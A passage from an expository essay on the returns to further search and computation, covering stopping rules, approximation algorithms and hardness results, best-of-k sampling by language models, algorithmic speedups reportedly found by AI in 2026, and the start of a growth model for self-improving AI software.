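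If every extra year is worth as much as the last, the value of her life has no upper bound, and whatever lifespan she chooses, she could have asked for one longer by any amount. Arntzenius and colleagues say that in this case we should stop asking which choice is rational and only rank the choices. Two years is better than one, and three is better still. This ranking is correct, but she still has to name a number, and the ranking places every number below another.

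Nor can she treat the choice like picking between identical cans of soup. Schmidtz points out that no two days are equally good for drinking the wine, so whichever day she picks, she knowingly passes over a better one. He considers it irrational for a seller to do this by taking the smaller of two offers, but the seller could have avoided it and the immortal can't.

More computing power would not help her, but a small penalty for waiting would make her problem easier. If each day's wait reduced her payoff by 0.01, she should drink the wine on day 6, just as the searcher with halving gains stopped after six steps. If the penalty were a millionth, the best day would be day 19. With no penalty, there would be no best day, even for an agent that could calculate the value of every day at once. Such an agent would still need a rule for when to stop, and it could not derive one from its preferences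 about the wine.

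## How much cheaper a near-optimal solution is

How much effort an agent saves by accepting a near-optimal solution depends on how steeply the required effort rises near the optimum, which varies by problem. Helsgaun's first tour of the Korean bars took an hour to compute and was at most 0.09% longer than the shortest possible. For some other problems, guaranteeing a result within 10% of the best is NP-hard, as is finding the best.

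### Thin and heavy tails

Suppose an agent draws options at random and keeps the best. How much it gains from more draws depends on the upper tail of the distribution, the part that contains the very good options. A normal distribution (the bell curve), which adult heights roughly follow, has a thin tail, so values far above the average are extremely rare. A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, as fortunes and city populations do. The version used here has an exponent of 2 and a smallest value of 1, so the chance that a draw exceeds x is 1/x². On average, one draw in 100 exceeds 10, and one in 10,000 exceeds 100.

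| Draws | Expected best, normal (standard deviations above average) | Expected best, Pareto (multiples of the smallest value) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 177 |

In the Pareto column, the expected best is about 1.77 times the square root of the number of draws, so taking a hundred times as many draws makes it ten times as large. In the normal column, each tenfold increase in draws adds less to the expected best than the one before.

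Both columns show diminishing returns with no ceiling, but the returns diminish at very different rates. Between the 10th and the 100th draw, each draw from the normal distribution adds about 0.011 standard deviations on average. Between the 1,000th and the 10,000th, it adds about 160 times less. For the Pareto distribution, the average gain falls only tenfold between the same two ranges.

An employer with 10,000 applicants might interview 100 of them. If the applicants' value to the firm follows a normal distribution, the best of the 100 will exceed the average applicant by about 65% as much as the best of all 10,000 does. With a Pareto distribution the figure is 9%, and interviewing 1,000 would raise it only to 31%.

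The reservation value also behaves differently with the Pareto distribution. An agent whose best option is worth z expects to gain exactly 1/z from another draw, so if each draw costs c, it should continue until it finds an option worth at least 1/c. At a cost of 0.01 per draw, this takes 10,000 draws on average, for a total cost of 100. If the cost per draw falls to 0.001, the average rises to a million draws and the total cost rises tenfold, to 1,000. With the normal distribution and the same costs in standard deviations, the average number of draws rises from 38 to about 300, and the total cost falls from 0.38 to 0.30.

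### Paying for precision

Random draws ignore a problem's structure, but an algorithm can often use it. Wayne (2005), in *Approximation Algorithms*, advises students facing an NP-hard optimisation problem to give up one of three things: polynomial running time (which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), solving every instance, or finding the optimum. Giving up the optimum helps only if near-optimal solutions are easier to find, as they are in the knapsack problem.

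A dispatcher loading a van has n items with known weights and values, and wants the most valuable load within a weight limit. If the values are whole numbers, she can solve the problem exactly with a table that lists, for every possible total value, the lightest set of items with that value. She fills in the table by considering one item at a time, then picks the highest value whose set is within the limit. This takes roughly n²V steps, where V is the value of the most valuable item. With 100 items worth up to $1 million each, that is about 10 billion steps.

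Kuhn, in *Knapsack Approximation Scheme*, shortens the table by rounding:

1. Leave out any item that is too heavy to fit in the van by itself.
2. Choose a margin ε, and express every value in units of εV/n, rounding up. The most valuable item is then worth n/ε units.
3. Solve the problem exactly, using the rounded values and the true weights.

Rounding changes the value of each item by less than one unit. No load has more than n items, so the total error is at most n units, which is εV. The best load is worth at least V, because the most valuable item fits in the van by itself. The dispatcher therefore loses at most a fraction ε of the best possible value. The number of steps is about n³/ε, which for her 100 items gives these figures:

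| Margin | Size of one unit | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | 10 million |
| 1% | $100 | 100 million |
| 0.1% | $10 | 1 billion |
| 0.01% | $1 | 10 billion |

Making the margin of error ten times smaller makes the computation take ten times as long. At a margin of 0.01%, the rounding unit is one dollar, so rounding no longer saves any work. The margin can also overstate the possible error. With a 10% margin, the error can't exceed $100,000, which is only 0.5% of a load worth $20 million.

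Computer scientists call a method like this a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. It reaches any margin the user asks for, in time polynomial in both the number of items and 1/ε. The fastest current scheme is a randomised method from *A Note on Truly Subquadratic Time FPTAS for Knapsack* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026), whose running time grows roughly as n + (1/ε)^1.981. For 1,000 items and a 1% margin, this comes to about 10,000, compared with 100 billion for Kuhn's scheme. These figures omit constants and slowly growing factors that could be large in practice.

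Precision takes more computation in the new scheme, since a margin ten times smaller multiplies the second term by 96. *A Nearly Quadratic-Time FPTAS for Knapsack* (2023), by the same researchers, had reached a power of 2 and described this as essentially the best possible if no faster algorithm existed for a related problem. Other researchers found such an algorithm in 2026.

### When near-optimal is no easier

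Accepting a near-optimal solution brings no such saving in computation for MAX-3SAT. An instance is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each condition has three parts and holds if at least one of them does. The aim is to choose values that make as many conditions as possible hold.

If an agent chooses the values by tossing coins, each condition has a 1/8 probability of failing, because all three of its parts must fail, so on average 7/8 of the conditions hold. The agent can also guarantee 7/8 by setting one variable at a time, always picking the value that would leave more conditions true on average if it chose the remaining variables at random. This takes very little computing.

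Håstad (2002), in *Some optimal inapproximability results*, proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the optimum above 7/8 is NP-hard. Håstad (2008), in *Approximation of constraint satisfaction problems*, outlines the argument. Suppose somebody had a fast method that always achieved at least 90% of the optimum. They could then find out whether any list of conditions can hold in full, which is itself an NP-hard problem:

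1. Convert the list into a longer one, using Håstad's construction. If all the original conditions can hold together, so can all the new ones. If they can't, no choice of values makes more than 88% of the new conditions hold.
2. Run the fast method on the new list.
3. If at least 90% of the new conditions hold, the original list can hold in full. If fewer do, it can't.

The same result holds if the 88% is replaced by any figure above 87.5%. In the worst case, then, an agent can get seven-eighths of the optimum with little computation but can't count on getting more, so it gains nothing by lowering its standard from 100% of the optimum to 90%.

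In a related problem, good solutions are much harder to find when the best one satisfies almost all the conditions than when it satisfies all of them. Each condition is an equation that fixes whether the sum of three variables, each 0 or 1, is odd or even. If all the equations can hold at once, Gaussian elimination finds a solution quickly. But if only 99% of them can, Håstad's theorem shows that it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy even 51%, barely more than the half that coin tosses satisfy on average.

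Results of this kind now cover many more problems. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than semidefinite programming does. This standard technique solves a looser version of the problem and converts the answer into a solution of the original.

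One example is placing guards at street corners so that every street has a guard on at least one end. A simple method is to pick an unguarded street, put guards at both ends, and repeat until every street is guarded. The picked streets share no corners, and any solution needs at least one guard on each of them, so this method uses at most twice the minimum number of guards. Håstad showed that guaranteeing less than 7/6 times the minimum is NP-hard. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists the new proofs, the same is true of any fixed factor below two, so the simple method has essentially the best guarantee a fast algorithm can offer, unless NP-hard problems like this one have fast exact algorithms.

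| Problem | What a fast method can guarantee | Guaranteeing more |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | Any margin above zero | Takes longer as the margin shrinks |
| MAX-3SAT | 7/8 of the optimum | NP-hard |
| Equations with odd or even sums | 1/2 of the optimum | NP-hard |
| Guards at street corners | At most twice the minimum | NP-hard |

These results apply to the worst case. Håstad's hard lists come from an elaborate construction, and the lists an agent meets in practice may be far easier. NP-hardness also does not establish how slow the best exact method must be, and many estimates of that relied on a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the conjecture, together with a version written for a computer to check. The disproof does not show that P equals NP, which would mean that such problems have polynomial-time solutions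 (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*), so the entries in the table stand.

### Finding the best tour and knowing it

In practice, finding the shortest tour in a travelling salesman problem can take far less time than proving that it is the shortest. Helsgaun had found the shortest tour of the Korean bars by the second day, but the whole computation, including the proof, took three months. The Korean problem is the largest instance based on a road map that anyone has solved to proven optimality. The largest of any kind comes from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories, which researchers solved in 2005 and 2006. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes it.

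Long before the proof, Helsgaun had good reason to think his tour was optimal. Within four days of receiving the data, he had found tours of the same length in three independent runs. Much the same had happened with a tour of 40,426 Japanese shops, which turned out to be optimal. But runs that agree can all have missed a shorter tour, and Helsgaun's program doesn't guarantee that its tours are optimal.

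The guarantee came from a lower bound. The University of Waterloo team started with an easier problem, in which a salesman may split himself and send half along each of two roads. Every real tour is also a solution to this problem, so its shortest solution can't be longer than the shortest tour. The team then added rules that every real tour obeys, which ruled out fractional solutions and raised the bound. When progress slowed, they chose a structure, such as a single link, and considered the tours that use it separately from those that don't. They could discard a group of tours once its lower bound showed that none was shorter than Helsgaun's.

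This final search covered 2,121 branches and took 10.2 of the computation's 44 processor-years. For the 49,603 American historic sites, the search had covered 830,505 branches and taken 178.7 processor-years. The team had put more computing into raising the bounds in the Korean case so that the search would need fewer branches.

Proving that a tour is optimal can take a very long time even when the bound is already close to the tour's length. Vercesi and Buchanan (2026), in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, constructed problems of this kind. The constraints in the title are rules that stop a solution from breaking up into separate loops. There is one for every possible group of stops, but solvers usually need only a small share of them. In the paper's hardest family, where a journey may take longer in one direction than the other, the number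 needed grows by about 62% with each added stop. On other instances, set on a flat map, the Concorde solver's running time grew exponentially even though the initial bound was extremely close to the optimum. An agent that accepted a tour within that small gap of the bound would avoid nearly all of that work.

### More attempts by a language model

A language model can also use extra computing to look for a better answer after its training is over, which researchers call test-time computation. It can reason at greater length, or make many attempts at the same question. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

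1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has probability p = 0.1 of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 65% after ten attempts and 99% after 44. If p is 0.001, the chance is still only 63% after a thousand attempts.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and 56% when a bug counted as fixed if any of 250 attempts succeeded. Each extra attempt adds less because the model fixes the easier bugs early, and any one attempt at the remaining bugs is unlikely to succeed.

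On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a whole set of problems, success improves much more slowly, following a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a heavy tail of problems that the model almost never solves. For example, if p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all k attempts fail is 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts then leave about 9% of problems unsolved and a hundred leave about 1%, even though a problem with p = 0.5 has less than one chance in a thousand of remaining unsolved after ten attempts.

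All of this assumes that someone can recognise a correct attempt. Software tests can catch many faults, but most questions have no such check. Brown and colleagues found that at least one of 10,000 attempts was correct for more than 95% of the mathematics problems they tested. But common ways of picking the correct answer, such as taking the most frequent one or having another model score the attempts, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

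Taking the most frequent answer from several attempts can make results worse. Suppose each question has one tempting wrong answer. On 60% of questions the model is right 85% of the time, and on the other 40% it is right 45% of the time. More attempts make the majority answer more likely to be right on the easier questions, but more likely to be wrong on the harder ones.

| Attempts per question | Questions the majority gets right |
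|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 7 | 75% |
| 21 | 73% |
| 101 | 66% |

The score rises for up to seven attempts because the improvement on the easier questions outweighs the loss on the harder ones. After that, results on the easier questions can improve almost no further, so the loss on the harder ones pulls the score down. With enough attempts it falls to 60%, which is worse than with a single attempt.

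Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues describe tasks where this happened, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. They designed the tasks to expose such failures, so the results don't show how often they happen in ordinary use.

### What the agent has to measure

An agent that draws options at random needs to know how much better than its current best an improvement is likely to be. In the Pareto example, half of the options that beat the current best beat it by more than 41%, however good it already is. In the normal example, if the current best is two standard deviations above the average, half of the options that beat it are at least 14% further above the average. At three standard deviations, the figure is 7%. If the best few options found so far differ widely in value,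 the agent has some evidence of a heavy tail and a reason to keep searching.

When the agent uses an algorithm, recent progress is a poor guide by itself, because a period without improvement could mean that the solution is almost optimal or that the method is stuck. A bound on the best possible value can distinguish the two. The agent can also test its method on smaller problems of the same kind that it can solve exactly, to see how far short the method falls and how the time needed grows with size. Worst-case theorems can't replace these tests, because the agent's own problems may be much easier than the worst case, as most travelling salesman problems are. But if an opponent picks hard problems on purpose, the worst case is the relevant one.

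For a language model, the key measurement is how often the selected answer is correct as the number of attempts grows. This accuracy can level off long before the share of questions with at least one correct attempt stops rising. To measure it, the user needs questions that resemble the real ones and have known answers. The user should check easy and hard questions separately, since an average can hide losses on the hard ones.

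Rare prizes are hard to detect by sampling. Suppose one option in 10,000 is worth 1,000 and all the others are worth about 1. An agent that has drawn 100 options has a 99% chance of having seen only options worth about 1. If so, another draw would still improve on its best option by about 0.1 on average, so the agent should carry on if each draw reduces its payoff by 0.01. But its 100 draws give it almost no evidence that the prizes exist, so it would need some other reason to believe that they do.

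## Whether the search for better algorithms has an end

The amount of computing needed to find a solution depends on the algorithm, so an agent with limited computing power can look for a faster algorithm as well as a better solution. Mathematicians have proved that some problems have an algorithm that no other can substantially beat and that others have no fastest algorithm, but nobody knows which is true of most problems.

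Computer scientists usually compare algorithms by growth rate, or how fast the number of steps rises with the problem size, n. Growth rates ignore constant factors, so 5n² steps and 100n² steps count as equal. Logarithms here are to base 2, so the logarithm of a million is about 20.

### A proved limit

Suppose a program must put n different numbers in order, and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. The numbers could start in any of n! orders, where n! is 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can produce at most 2ᵏ different sequences of outcomes. If 2ᵏ is less than n!, at least two starting orders produce the same sequence. The program will then rearrange both in the same way and get at least one of them wrong. It therefore needs

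k ≥ log(n!)

Half of the factors in n! are at least n/2, so log(n!) is at least (n/2) log(n/2), which grows like n log n.

Any method that sorts a million numbers by comparing them needs at least about 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, never needs more than 18.95 million, so no such method can improve on its worst case by more than 2.5% at this size. Even that improvement may be impossible, because counting sequences gives only a lower bound. For 12 numbers the bound is 29 comparisons, but an exhaustive computer search in the 1960s found that 30 are necessary.

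A lower bound like this one rules out faster algorithms only among the methods it covers, in this case sorting by comparisons. A teacher with a million exam scores between 0 and 100 can count how many students got each score and write the scores out in order, without comparing any two of them. This takes roughly n steps for n scores.

### Problems with no fastest program

In *A Machine-Independent Theory of the Complexity of Recursive Functions* (1967), Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For any speed-up that a computer can calculate, such as cutting t steps to log t, there is a yes-or-no problem for which any program can be replaced by one that is faster by at least that much on all inputs beyond a certain size. The faster program can be replaced in the same way, and so on without end.

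The running times in this example are towers of 2s. A tower of height 3 is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, or 16, and a tower of height 5 is a number with 19,729 digits. Taking a logarithm removes one level from the tower. Because the tower's height grows with n, large enough inputs always leave another level to remove.

Blum built the problem by deciding its correct answers one input at a time:

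1. Number all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. On input n, give program i a time limit equal to a tower of height n − i.
2. Among the first n programs, find the lowest-numbered one that answers within its limit and hasn't yet been ruled out. Make the correct answer the opposite of what it gives, which rules it out.
3. Any program that solves the problem is never ruled out, so from some input onwards it must always exceed its limit.

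A solver for the problem has to repeat this construction, and it spends nearly all its time running the lowest-numbered programs, which have the longest time limits. Each program is ruled out at most once, so a finite list can record which of the first 100 are ever ruled out, and on which inputs. A solver with that list built in doesn't have to run those 100 programs, so its running time is about 100 levels lower. Extending the list to the first 101 programs lowers the running time by another level.

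The list always exists, but no general method can compile it, because a program that has not been ruled out yet may be ruled out later. Blum proved in 1971 that no procedure can turn every program for such a problem into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs, so a searcher may know that a faster program exists and have no reliable way to find it.

Blum's speedup theorem has little bearing on ordinary computing. Blum designed the problem so that every program for it can be replaced by a faster one, and the faster program may gain its advantage only on inputs too large for anyone to use. The theorem also requires inputs of unlimited size, whereas a machine with finite memory always has a best program.

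### Trying every program at once

For many problems, an answer is easy to check. For example, multiplying the proposed factors of a large number shows whether they are correct. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure for such problems that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor. It runs all possible programs side by side, checks whatever they produce, and stops at the first correct answer. A program that is l bits long gets about 1/2ˡ of the computing time. If that program would find the answer in t steps by itself, the whole procedure takes about 2ˡ × t steps, plus the time for checking.

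The factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so no program can have a better growth rate than Levin's procedure, ignoring the time spent checking solutions. In terms of growth rate, the search for better algorithms for these problems ended in 1973. But the procedure is useless in practice. If the best program were only 100 bits long, about the length of a 12-letter word, 2ˡ would be around 10³⁰. A job that took that program one second would take Levin's procedure about three trillion times the age of the universe.

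No one knows the procedure's growth rate either. Whether it finds solutions to NP-hard puzzles in polynomial time depends on whether P equals NP. An agent can therefore have an algorithm with the best possible growth rate without knowing that rate.

Marcus Hutter extended the idea to problems whose answers are hard to check, in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). His algorithm starts with any correct program, however slow. It spends part of its time searching for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time, and most of the rest running the program with the best time limit found so far. Compared with any program p that has such a proof, its running time is at most

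5t + d × (time to calculate t) + c

where t is p's proved time limit and d and c do not depend on the input. The factor of 5 is modest, but c includes the search for the proof. A proof only 1,000 bits long would make c more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

Hutter's result is compatible with Blum's. Some of the faster programs for Blum's problem must lack proofs that Hutter's algorithm can use. Otherwise, the algorithm would match all of them to within a constant factor, which Blum's result rules out.

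Almost all practical improvement remains to be made in the constant factors. A programmer who writes a good 100-bit program avoids Levin's factor of 10³⁰ without changing the growth rate.

### The Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform takes n samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, and calculates how strongly each of n frequencies is present. Each result is a weighted sum of all n samples, so the obvious method takes about n² operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which divides the samples into two halves, transforms each half in the same way and combines the results. Halving the samples until the pieces are tiny takes about log n rounds, and combining the results takes about n operations per round, for a total of about n log n. For a million samples, that is around 20 million operations instead of a trillion.

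No one found a method with a better growth rate for the next 61 years. The proofs that n log n operations were necessary all covered only restricted kinds of method, as Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof, for example, applies only to methods that never multiply by a constant larger than 1.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes slightly fewer than n log n operations. Aaronson described the new exponent of the logarithm, previously 1, as 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". Within days, Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, listed a much larger reduction with a computer-checked proof. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the correct exponent is one half.

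The table shows how many operations each method would save on a million samples if all had the same constant factor as the fast Fourier transform, which they don't.

| Date | Exponent of log n | Operations saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1 | – |
| 6 October 2026 | 1 − 10⁻¹³ | 3 in 10 trillion |
| 11 October 2026 | 0.99898 | 0.3% |
| 24 November 2026 | 0.5 | 78% |

People now know where this search ends because the November result includes a lower bound. In September, after six decades without progress, they might have wrongly concluded that n log n was the limit. In early October, they might have wrongly concluded from the tiny size of the first improvement that little remained to gain.

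This lower bound applies to linear circuits, in which each operation, or gate, multiplies two available values by any constants and adds the results. OpenAI proved that every such circuit for the Fourier transform needs at least a constant times n√(log n) gates. It also proved that n(log n)^(1/2 + ε) gates are enough for any ε above zero, up to a constant factor that may depend on ε. Any further improvement must therefore be by a factor smaller than every fixed positive power of log n.

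According to Maier, the two halves of the proof use different ideas. For the lower bound, OpenAI showed that a small circuit would allow the transform's table of weights to be split into two simpler tables, one with few non-zero entries and one with low rank, meaning that its rows are all combinations of a few basic rows. The Fourier transform's weights can't be split this way unless the circuit has about n√(log n) gates. The faster method processes many inputs together, predicts most of the results with a polynomial, and corrects the few predictions that fail.

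Before November, nobody had proved, without such restrictions, that any specific linear calculation needs more than a constant times n gates. The best possible method for the Fourier transform might have needed anywhere between n and just under n log n gates.

Phones and scanners will keep using the fast Fourier transform. The model counts only gates, whereas real programs spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory. Maier also notes that at a million samples, even a perfect implementation could save at most a factor of four to five, before accounting for the new method's constant factors.

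### Multiplying integers

The method taught in schools for multiplying two n-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps. Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that people believed for millennia that this was the fastest method. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster one.

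To multiply 12 by 34, the school method needs four products of single digits: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's method needs only three. The first two are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 4 = 8, and the third is (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting 3 and 8 from 21 leaves 10, which is the sum of the other two school products, 1 × 4 and 2 × 3. The answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. The same trick works if each "digit" is half of a long number, and it can be repeated on the halves. For numbers with 1,024 digits, ten rounds of halving reduce the number of single-digit products from about a million to 59,049.

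Later methods used the Fourier transform. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reached n log n log log n steps in 1971, and in 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method that takes n log n steps. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) says that n log n was "widely believed to be optimal".

OpenAI's October release included a faster algorithm that takes about n(log n)^(1 − ε) steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸². Vitalik (2026) explains the saving in *What AI math is like*. The algorithm arranges the digits in a grid with many dimensions and carries out the Fourier transform along every dimension at once. This breaks the work into huge batches of a simpler operation, the Walsh transform, which the algorithm can do slightly faster in a batch than one at a time.

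By 12 October, according to Big O Speedrun, other people had raised ε to 0.0016, a roughly 10⁵²-fold increase. The improvement is still no use for real calculations. Even if the constant factors were equal, halving the running time would require numbers so long that writing down how many bits they had would take about 10¹⁸⁸ bits, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Harvey nevertheless calls the result a "gobsmackingly enormous improvement". The two previous advances had each removed a factor smaller than log log n, and any fixed power of log n, however small, eventually becomes far larger than that. His judgement is correct about growth rates, but the October algorithm makes no practical difference to someone who has numbers to multiply.

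### Multiplying matrices

The school method for multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers, with n rows and n columns needs n³ multiplications. In 1969 Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same method works on larger matrices divided into four blocks, so doubling n multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8. The number of steps therefore grows as n to the power of log₂ 7, or about 2.807.

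The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω (omega), is the lowest power of n that the number of steps for multiplying two n-by-n matrices can get arbitrarily close to. The table shows how the best known upper limit on ω fell, and the value of n raised to that limit when n is 10,000.

| Date | Upper limit on ω | n to that power (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 170 |
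| 1978 | 2.796 | 153 |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 12 |
| 1986 | 2.479 | 8.2 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 3.2 |
| 2012 | 2.3729 | 3.1 |
| 2024 | 2.3713 | 3.1 |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | 1.1 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 1.0 |

The limit fell by only 0.004 between 1990 and 2024 because of the method researchers were using. In 2015, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall showed that a wide class of variations on that method could never reach 2.3078. OpenAI's proofs started from a different problem, polynomial multiplication, and lowered the limit by 0.12 within weeks.

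*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proved that the new method also had a limit, because its ingredients could not give an exponent below 9/4, or 2.25. In October this limit looked much like the 2015 finding, and another approach might have gone lower. Many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2, which is the lowest possible value because an algorithm has to write down all n² entries of the product.

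On 24 November OpenAI proved that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the lower bound than by the value, because he had not expected proving that ω is above 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes a proof by contradiction. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 could repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the items in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate proof allows.

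The result also applies to matrices of any given size. Multiplying two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is half a billion for n = 10,000. The school method uses a trillion multiplications, so the bound leaves room for a 2,000-fold reduction but doesn't guarantee that any method achieves it. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size", and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) had to construct an explicit algorithm separately.

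Matrix multiplication has no best algorithm of Strassen's type. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved in 1982 that any fixed recipe like his can be replaced by another with a slightly lower exponent. The exponents approach a limit without reaching it, as the value of the EverBetter Wine approaches 1. The limit is unknown but is at least 2, so a searcher can calculate the most that any further improvement in the exponent could be worth, and stop when that is less than the effort of finding it.

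### How often algorithms improve

Most problems have received less attention than these famous ones. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to survey 113 families of algorithms, where a family is the set of algorithms for one problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all since the first algorithm, while 14% had improved so much that they could be used in entirely new ways.

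For problems with a million items, about 30% of the algorithm families had improved at least as fast as computer hardware. For a billion items, the figure was 43%, because a better growth rate saves more on larger problems.

The survey measures how many improvements people found, not how many were possible. A family of algorithms may have gone without improvement because its first algorithm was already optimal, like merge sort, or because nobody had thought of anything better. Until October 2026, the Fourier transform's record would have fit either explanation. The survey also compares growth rates for the hardest inputs, so it misses most gains from better programming.

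Those gains can be very large. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Charles Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues multiplied two matrices with 4,096 rows each. A simple Python program took about seven hours. They rewrote it in a faster language, used all the machine's processor cores, arranged the data to suit its memory and added special instructions. The final version took 0.41 seconds, which is more than 60,000 times faster, and it still used the school method with n³ multiplications. Reducing the exponent from 3 to 9/4 would cut the work by a factor of only 512 at this size, even if the constant factors were equal.

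Constant-factor speedups have limits too. The final program ran at about 40% of the processor's maximum rate of arithmetic, so making it more than about two and a half times faster would require better hardware or an algorithm that does fewer operations.

### What would settle the matter

No general test can determine whether a program has the best possible growth rate, because such a test could also determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Given any program Q, one could write another program that counts the ones in a string of n bits, but first runs Q for n steps and wastes an enormous amount of time if Q has finished by then. This counting program has the best possible growth rate if and only if Q never finishes, so testing it would reveal whether Q finishes.

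A searcher can still settle particular cases by finding a lower bound that matches the best known algorithm. The bound must not rest on an unproved assumption, which may turn out to be false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did. Some lower bounds assumed that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. In October 2026 an AI-generated algorithm reduced the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, and Big O Speedrun lists a computer-checked proof of 1.962 from a few days later.

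A correct lower bound may also be too low to end the search. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a lower bound for computing the permanent, a number calculated from a matrix by the determinant's formula without the minus signs. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of arithmetic operations must grow faster than any polynomial in n, the number of rows. But the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, far more than either bound, so much better algorithms may still exist.

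When the bounds match, an automated searcher can confirm it as well as a person can. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes rebuilding the computer-checked proof about matrix multiplication and confirming it with two separate checking programs. Checking a proof like this takes far less work than discovering it. The searcher must also check that the bound applies to the resource it is short of, because a limit on arithmetic is of little use to a firm whose computers spend most of their time fetching data from memory.

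The best growth rate for integer multiplication is still unknown. Harvey suggests the name "exponent of integer multiplication" for the lowest power of log n that algorithms can approach. This exponent is now known to be below 1, and it can't be below 0 because any method has to read both numbers, which takes about n steps. For numbers with a million bits, n log n is about 20 times n, so a better growth rate could save at most a factor of about 20 if the constants stayed the same.

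## How fast the returns to improving AI software fall

Nobody has proved a limit on how good AI software can get, as people have for sorting by comparisons or multiplying matrices, so researchers estimate how quickly improvements become harder to find. Software here means everything in an AI system except the hardware, including its algorithms, training data and code. As a self-improving system's software gets better, the same computers can do more research labour. Progress speeds up if that labour grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and slows down if it doesn't.

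Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple example in which an automated researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the total never reaches eight months, however many doublings follow. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates in the second because the number of researchers doubles each time while the number of papers needed rises by only half.

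### The growth equation

Most estimates use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the growth of technology:

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the quality of the software, for example the amount of useful work it gets out of a given computer. dA/dt is how fast A rises, E is the current research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra research effort speeds up improvement. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how fast improvements get harder to find. If β were 0, constant effort would raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that percentage halves each time A quadruples.

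Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and that E rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with a multiple of A and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

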